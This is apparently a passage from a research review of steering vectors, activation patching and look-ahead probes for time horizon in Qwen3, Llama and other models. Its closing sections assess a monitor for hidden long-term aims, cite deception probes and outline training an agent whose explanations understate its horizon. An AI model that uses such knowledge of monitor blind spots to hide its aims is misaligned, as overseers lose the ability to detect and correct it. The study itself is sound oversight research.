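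The consistent depth is good evidence that Qwen3 models of different sizes handle these prompts in similar stages. However, the residual-stream and attention results are nearly the same observation. The model computes its answer from the last token's residual stream, so patching that stream near the end of the network has to restore the answer. The curve shows only when the deciding information reaches the last token, and attention carries it there. As with the attention block at layer 24, the same may happen in any two-way choice, whether or not it involves time.

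Rios-Sialer and colleagues also conclude that the mechanism becomes more distributed as models grow. The best attention recovery was 0.86 to 0.92 in the smallest models (0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters) but only 0.18 to 0.30 in those with 4 to 14 billion. Their own warning that the smallest models' scores are unstable undermines this conclusion. A small model may barely distinguish the two prompts, which makes the denominator in the formula tiny. For example, if a patch raises y by 0.2, recovery is 0.025 when the clean and corrupted values are 4 and −4, but 1 when they are 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers therefore trust the location of the peaks more than their height. But the claim about distribution depends on height, and the drop occurs exactly between the models covered by the warning and the larger ones.

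Models with similar patching curves can still behave differently. The curves for the two versions of Qwen3-4B matched closely, and patching located the stage at which these models settle a choice. But the original model tended to choose payouts that arrive too late, while the Instruct version mostly followed the order of the options, so they evidently settle the choice in different ways.

### Steering on the myopic-reward questions

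Evidence from another model family has to come from the older myopic-reward questions, which offer a small sum now or a larger one later. These questions concern time preference, not the difference between short-term and long-term advice. Their vectors also point the opposite way, because they are meant to make the model take the immediate reward more often.

This line of work began in 2023 with *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The researchers built each vector from many contrasting pairs, instead of the single pair used in an earlier method, and added it at every token after the prompt. Braun notes that the paper already reported that effects varied between behaviours, that very strong steering made the text less fluent, and that a vector lost much of its effect when applied far from the layer it came from. This last limit is somewhat at odds with the result in Qwen3-4B,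 where a vector from layer 26 worked best when applied four to seven layers earlier, though that may not count as far.

A later paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), examined individual questions as well as averages. The researchers used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, with each set about a different behaviour. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on another 500. They steered at layer 13 of 32, a depth of 0.41, which is well below the range where patching had its effect in Qwen3. Braun's thesis, which uses myopic-reward as its worked example, describes the same experiments at greater length, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

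For each question they computed

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score that the model gives to a token before turning scores into probabilities, and the matching answer is the one that shows the behaviour. For the question about 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, the matching answer is the 10 dollars. If m falls when the researchers add the vector, steering has moved the model the wrong way on that question.

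Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the questions the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets. If the effects within a set follow a bell curve, a share of one third means their standard deviation is about 2.3 times the average effect. In the six sets that were easiest to steer, m rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, but 9.5% to 22.5% of questions still moved the wrong way. In the six hardest sets, about half moved the wrong way, which is what a vector with no consistent effect would produce.

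These results are a reason to re-examine the averages from Qwen3. At layer 44 of Qwen3-32B, steering added about 16 long-term choices per 100 questions. The model may have made 16 switches to the long-term option and none away from it, or 20 to it and 4 away. Someone using the vector to make a model's advice more far-sighted would want to know whether it made any answers more short-term, and on which questions.

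Tan and colleagues, whose work Braun reviews, come closest to comparing model families. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, an earlier Qwen model, on the same kind of questions. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, so they regard steerability as mostly a property of the dataset. This makes it more plausible that a behaviour that steers well in Qwen3 would also steer well in other models. But both models could also be responding to wording in one option that gives away the expected answer, which would make a dataset easy to steer in both regardless of how they represent the behaviour.

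### Predicting which vectors will fail

Braun found two measures that predict how reliably a vector steers a model. Both use only the activations from the training pairs, so researchers can compute them before steering.

One is how well the pairs agree on a direction. Let Δ(i) be the difference between the two activations in pair i. The steering vector s is the average of these differences, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between each Δ(i) and s. Pairs that point in different directions partly cancel out, so s ends up shorter than the differences it came from. If every difference has the same length L, the relationship is exact:

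average cosine = |s| / L

In the sets that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which by this formula gives an average cosine of about 0.5. In the hardest sets, it was more than four times as long, which gives an average cosine below 0.25. So even in the easiest sets, a typical pair's difference points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector meant to represent it.

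The more the pairs disagree, the more of them it takes for the vector to settle. If the scatter around s is random, a vector built from 10 pairs should have a cosine similarity of about 0.88 with the final vector when the pairs' average cosine similarity with s is 0.5, and about 0.63 when it is 0.25. Braun observed the same pattern, with vectors for more steerable behaviours settling sooner.

The other measure is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. It projects every activation onto the line through the two group averages and computes

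d′ = |μ(+) − μ(−)| / √(½(σ²(+) + σ²(−)))

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. For two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off in the middle labels 98% of activations correctly when d′ is 4 and 69% when it is 1. Across the 36 sets, a higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Braun points out that these are correlations and that both measures may reflect a common cause, namely whether the model has a single coherent direction for the behaviour.

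A probe's accuracy is a poor substitute for d′ along the steering vector. Whitened and logistic-regression directions separated the two groups with little or no overlap even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, so the near-perfect logistic probes in both Qwen3 studies are little help in predicting reliable steering. The difference in means is more relevant because Mráz and Shenk steer with it. It classified 96% of explicit answers and 77% of implicit ones correctly, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.5 and 1.5 if the two groups form equal bell curves. The lower d′ for implicit answers fits the weaker steering that Mráz and Shenk found on implicit questions, though a poorly placed cut-off could also explain some of the gap in accuracy.

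Agreement between pairs would be easy to check for Qwen3-4B. The difference-in-means vector at layer 26 has a length of 30.3. If the activations for the two answers in a typical pair are 60 apart, the average cosine between each pair's difference and this vector is about 0.5, as in the most steerable Llama 2 sets. If they are 150 apart, it is about 0.2, and steering would probably move many questions the wrong way. These thresholds might need adjusting because the Llama 2 pairs differ by a single token, while the time-horizon pairs differ by a whole answer, which leaves more room for irrelevant differences.

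Better training prompts do not seem to solve the problem. Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven types of prompt, varying whether the prompts included the answer, an instruction and five worked examples. The vectors steered about equally well, although the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The same datasets were easy or hard to steer with most of the vectors. On individual questions, though, the effects of different prompt types were often only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated, so two vectors can be equally good on average but fail on different questions. If time horizon is similar, the two published vectors are among many that would work, and there is no special reason to call any one of them *the* time-horizon direction.

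### Changed instructions and personas

Developers usually put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, ahead of the user's message. Tan and colleagues tested vectors with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. According to Braun, the vectors had consistently smaller effects with these instructions than without them, and they carried over best where the model already showed the behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a vector to correct a model. A vector for patience might work well on a model that is already patient but poorly on one instructed in its system prompt to maximise this quarter's sales.

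*Kernelized Activation Steering* tests steering on 50 held-out myopic-reward questions under a system prompt that opposes the behaviour. The unsteered model gave the short-sighted answer an average probability of 1.3%. Adding an ordinary linear vector raised this to 49.6%, and the paper's own non-linear method raised it to 58.5%.

So a linear push can counteract an instruction, but the resulting probability of 50% may only show that the vector stopped the model from telling the two options apart. The average could equally mean that the model switched completely on half the questions and hardly changed on the others, in which case the non-linear method's 9-point advantage amounts to four or five questions. A push that raised the probability to 90% would rule out simple confusion. The result would still only cover short-sighted choices about rewards, and a vector for advice about plans might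 behave differently.

A persona is another kind of instruction, and it can change a model's patience in odd ways. Qwen3-8B mostly chose to wait when it played a heroin user in treatment and reasoned before answering. That result doesn't show whether a persona also changes the effect of steering. Researchers could test this by repeating the money questions with the model playing a day trader and then a forester. The indifference multiplier might be 8 for the trader and 2 for the forester before steering. If the same steering halves both, the persona changes only the model's starting patience. If it halves the trader's multiplier but raises the forester's, the vector's effect depends on the persona, and a developer would have to test it under every persona the model might adopt.

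### Drift during a conversation

The time-horizon studies fitted their directions to single questions and answers, but people often talk to a model for many turns. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that linear representations can change dramatically over a conversation. They studied other concepts, so their results are only indirect evidence about time horizon. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for caution and leave multi-turn conversations to future work. They also report that the direction for deadlines seems unstable between positions within one prompt, although part of this instability may be an artefact of how they computed the direction.

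In the milder of two possible forms of drift, all activations shift along the direction, but the direction itself doesn't change. For example, a probe might score short-term answers at −1 and long-term answers at +1, with a cut-off at 0. After ten turns about pensions, those scores might rise to 1 and 3. The probe would then classify both kinds of answer as long-term, so a monitor built on it would fail. But the two kinds would be as far apart as before, and steering could still work. Some shift of this kind would be reasonable, since a five-year plan is long-term in a conversation about meals but short-term in one about forestry.

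In the more serious form, the direction itself rotates. If it rotates by an angle φ, a push of strength α along the old direction moves the activation only α·cos φ along the new one. That is half the push at 60 degrees and none at 90. Beyond 90 degrees, a vector meant to make the model more patient would make it less patient. The part of the push perpendicular to the new direction still changes the activation, which could damage the answers.

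Researchers could tell the two forms apart by placing each existing pair after conversations of 0, 5 and 20 turns on various subjects and refitting the difference in means each time. They could then compare each new direction with the original using cosine similarity, which is meaningful here because all the activations come from the same model and layer. They should also steer with the original vector at each point, because the refitted direction may change only because it reflects vocabulary from the conversation, while the model still responds to the original vector in the same way.

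## Whether the direction shows how far ahead the model itself plans

The short-term/long-term direction would not show how far ahead a model computes, even if it worked in every model and stayed fixed through a long conversation. A model needs little look-ahead to write about the distant future, and it can choose a rhyme several words in advance in a poem about the present. Researchers measure look-ahead with different experiments from those that produced the direction.

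### Accuracy against distance

The basic method is to train a probe on the activation at one token to predict the token k places later, then repeat this for larger values of k. Measurable look-ahead ends where the probe does no better than a predictor without access to the activations.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models to predict later tokens in general text. They counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five, and compared the probes with a unigram model, which predicts from token frequency alone. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was about the same as the unigram model's at every layer.

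A probe's accuracy can fall with distance for reasons other than short look-ahead. If a model picks its words partly at random, its text 50 tokens ahead depends on random draws that have not happened yet, and no probe could predict those. Researchers can estimate this limit on accuracy by sampling many continuations from the same point and checking how often they agree.

The scoring rule also affects how far ahead a model appears to plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to decode the upcoming actions of the model GPT-OSS-20B. The best probes were right 66% of the time for the next action, 7.3% for the next five and 3.8% for the next seven. A sequence counts as correct only if every action in it is right, so scores fall with length even when accuracy per action stays the same. A probe that got each successive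 action right 60% of the time would score 7.8% on five actions and 2.8% on seven. Accuracy per action may therefore hardly fall at all.

### Look-ahead in written reasoning

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured look-ahead while models reasoned in writing. One of their models was Qwen3-32B, which Mráz and Shenk steered. The other was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that they trained on their 12 tasks, expecting its more consistent reasoning to give an upper bound on look-ahead. Their probe for later tokens computes

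P(token δ places ahead) = softmax(GeLU((h + e(δ))·A)·B·L)

Here h is the activation and e(δ) is a learned vector that specifies the distance. The matrix A compresses the sum to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple non-linear function, B expands the result, and L is the model's own output matrix. Because GeLU is non-linear, the probe can pick up some information that a linear probe would miss.

In the trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined through the eighth token, the furthest tested, and declined most on questions about general knowledge.

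The clearest result comes from Parity, a task in which the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models count through the sequence in writing. After the second-last digit, a probe for the final answer gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, compared with 0.50 for guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. With one digit left, the model only had to check that digit, which was in the prompt, and update the count, but the probe showed no sign that it had done so before writing that step.

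On knowledge questions, a probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a gist rather than a plan, because the prediction was less accurate than the model's answer when told not to reason at all. The gist is still useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. When they let Qwen3-32B do so wherever the early probe was confident, it skipped reasoning on 16% of the questions in one commonsense test and none in Parity, and average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

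Since Qwen3-32B appears in both studies, researchers could test whether steering towards the long term makes the model plan further ahead by refitting these probes at steering strengths of −128, 0 and +128 and comparing the accuracy curves. If the curves stayed the same while the model's choices changed, the direction would affect which outcomes the model favours but not how far ahead it computes. The TravelPlanner gain doesn't show whether the model plans further ahead, because that test scores only the finished itinerary.

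### Finding a path through a graph

Planning further ahead helps with some tasks. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture to find paths. The prompt lists connected pairs of nodes in random order, and the model writes a route from node 1 to node 2. For example, given "5 9, 1 5, 9 2", it should write "1 5 9 2". Short paths have two intermediate nodes and long ones have four.

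They avoided training a probe to predict later tokens. Instead, they compressed all the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, did the same for the final-layer activation at each generated token, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From these counts they computed the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b)·log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))]

This is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. They divide each value by the largest in the same experiment and warn against comparing values across experiments.

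When the models wrote sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On short paths, however, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, and on long paths the information stayed fairly high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backwards from the goal.

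This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the node before the goal appears beside the goal in the prompt. A model can find it by matching one pair, without working out the rest of the route.

A further test addresses part of this problem by using prompts that each contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When a model wrote one correct path, its activations on the prompt contained six to eight times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. The decoy was in the prompt too, so the models must have done more than store the list. On long paths the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8, as expected if the models mainly identified the nodes next to the goal.

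These models were trained on a single task that requires planning. They show that training on next-token prediction can produce longer look-ahead, but not that Qwen3 has this look-ahead when someone asks it for investment advice.

### Decoding the next paragraph

A model's activations might encode the rough content of its next paragraph without specifying any of the words. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They tried two ways of reconstructing a paragraph from the residual stream at the break before it. In the first, they inserted the saved activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and had it generate text. In the second, they fitted a linear map from the activations to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate network turned into text.

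For comparison, they gave the model a blank prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They also had it write the paragraph again from the full preceding text.

| | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | Moderately detailed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Inserted activations | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| First 5 tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 17% |
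| First 10 tokens revealed | – | 51% | – |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Written again from the full text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The activations provided about as much information about the coming paragraph as five of its tokens. They often revealed its subject but seldom its details. The activations at the start of an answer were less useful for reconstructing an outline of the whole answer, except for its general subject.

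Pochinkov and colleagues also tracked a change of topic in Gemma-2-9B. Text decoded from tokens before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. They conclude that the model is relatively short-sighted and mostly represents the current paragraph.

### What the prompt already gives away

The last row of the table illustrates the main objection to all these studies, which is that a decoder can succeed even if the model hasn't planned anything. If the earlier text determines the subject of the next paragraph 99% of the time, a decoder can predict that subject well by detecting what the document is about. For example, a document on Roman roads will probably continue with Roman roads.

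The temporal-awareness project ran into this problem in the code-writing test from *What is temporal awareness?*, where a function's name and inputs predicted features of the code as well as the activations did. A programmer who saw the name "count_vowels" and an input called "text" would guess that the function loops over characters and returns a whole number. A probe that predicts the loop could likewise be relying on the name alone.

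Other apparent foresight has similar explanations. Xu and colleagues could predict the total length of the reasoning in Parity, but that length is roughly proportional to the length of the input. Their predictions were poor in another task, where the length depended on the route between two points in a graph. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models write lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. They could predict the third number ahead from the models' activations more accurately as the list grew, which they attribute to planning that improves as the model's own text accumulates. But the models always chose their most probable token, which often leads to repetition, and a repetitive list is easy to predict.

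A baseline has to be limited in some way to be informative. The activations at the end of a prompt are computed from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about the later text than the prompt does:

I(activations; later text) ≤ I(prompt; later text)

A powerful enough predictor could always match the probe using only the prompt, because it could run the model itself. But the model has already done computation on the text, so its activations may hold in simple form something that is hard to work out from the words. A sound baseline therefore receives the same text as the model but has no more capacity than the probe.

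The project says that it now runs a "baseline staircase" on every probe. One version of such a staircase would compare the probe with these predictors, in order:

1. The most common outcome.
2. Obvious cues, such as a function's name and inputs or the length of the prompt.
3. A classifier that uses word counts or averaged word vectors from all the text so far.
4. The same probe on an untrained copy of the network.
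5. The same probe on a different, smaller language model that processes the same text.

The fifth step, which tests whether a small model's activations predict the large model's output equally well, is the most demanding. If they do, the probe is detecting what any competent reader could infer from the text, not the large model's own plan.

The final answer in Parity is a fair test of planning because no single word or digit reveals it. Xu and colleagues' probe predicted this answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit. Their probes for later tokens worked further ahead in Parity than in most tasks, but the written reasoning in Parity follows a regular pattern, which is itself a simple cue. Probes succeeded over longer distances mostly where simple cues were available, with path-finding as a partial exception.

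Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the activations contain the information, so researchers also need to change the activations to test whether the model uses it. Ma and Rui did this with rhyming couplets. After the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model has to end the next line with a word like "night", on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme well. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the activation at "fright" did switch the rhyme. Those two models evidently retrieve the rhyme from the first line's last word when they generate the rhyming word.

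### Comparing internal and stated horizons

The temporal-awareness project proposes a monitor that would treat a gap between a model's stated and internal horizons as a warning. *What we score*, another of the project's pages, claims that a probe could flag drift before it appears in the output. As support, the project cites other researchers' probes, which detected deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with scores of up to 0.999.

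Deception is an imperfect comparison because researchers can arrange for a model to lie, so they know the right answer for each example. Nobody has an independent record of how far ahead a model is planning internally, so a probe for that can't be scored in the same way.

The proposal also assumes that a probe score can be converted into a length of time. A stated horizon might be two weeks, while a probe returns a number such as 3.2. Without calibration, the monitor can't check whether the two match.

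A more serious assumption is that the probe detects what the model will do rather than what the text already says. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on four reasoning models and six sets of questions, including the myopic-reward questions. The researchers cut each response after every sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each cut, and counted how many completions showed the behaviour, such as taking the immediate reward. Linear probes trained on activations from all these points predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on activations from final answers did much worse, especially when applied early in the reasoning.

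Both published time-horizon directions come from finished answers, so they resemble the kind of probe that failed. A probe meant to give early warning should be trained on unfinished reasoning, labelled with what the model went on to do. It would still need the staircase, because the model may already have written "waiting seems better" by the time the probe predicts that it will wait.

A model could favour a distant payoff at every step without computing the steps in between, much as people save for retirement without knowing how they will spend the money. The short look-ahead found in most of these studies is therefore not evidence against hidden long-term aims, and even a probe that measured look-ahead perfectly could miss such an aim.

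Finally, good advice often produces the gap between stated horizon and activations that the proposal treats as suspicious. Suppose a user asks what to do with a bonus this week. The model considers interest, retirement and job security, then recommends paying off a credit card by Friday. Its stated horizon is a few days, but its activations may well score as long-term, in which case the monitor would flag good advice.

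Such false alarms could easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a hidden long-term aim, and the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would raise 9 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

### An experiment that could validate the monitor

To validate the monitor, researchers need models whose planning horizons they have set themselves. They could train two copies of an agent to run a simulated shop, rewarding one for this week's profit and the other for profit over five years. They would also train both to give the same short-term explanations for their decisions. The five-year agent's explanations would then describe a shorter horizon than the one it was trained on, which is the kind of gap the monitor is meant to detect.

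Next, they would record activations while each agent discusses a short-term subject, such as today's deliveries, and a long-term one, such as the lease. If the probe's score changed by 2 between subjects but only 0.1 between agents, the probe would be a topic detector. A useful monitor's score would change much more between agents than between subjects, including for agents and subjects not used to fit the probe or set the alarm threshold.

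The monitor would also have to beat a second language model that reads the same transcripts and guesses which agent wrote them. If that model did equally well, there would be no reason to look at activations. Because the monitor is supposed to give early warning, it should raise the alarm before the five-year agent becomes likely to sacrifice this week's profit, and before the transcript reveals the decision. Researchers could find where the sacrifice becomes likely by restarting the agent from many points in a run, as Kortukov and colleagues did with reasoning.

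A monitor that passed would have been shown to work only on time horizons that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A long-term aim that emerged during ordinary training might look different in the activations, and researchers would have no labelled examples of it.
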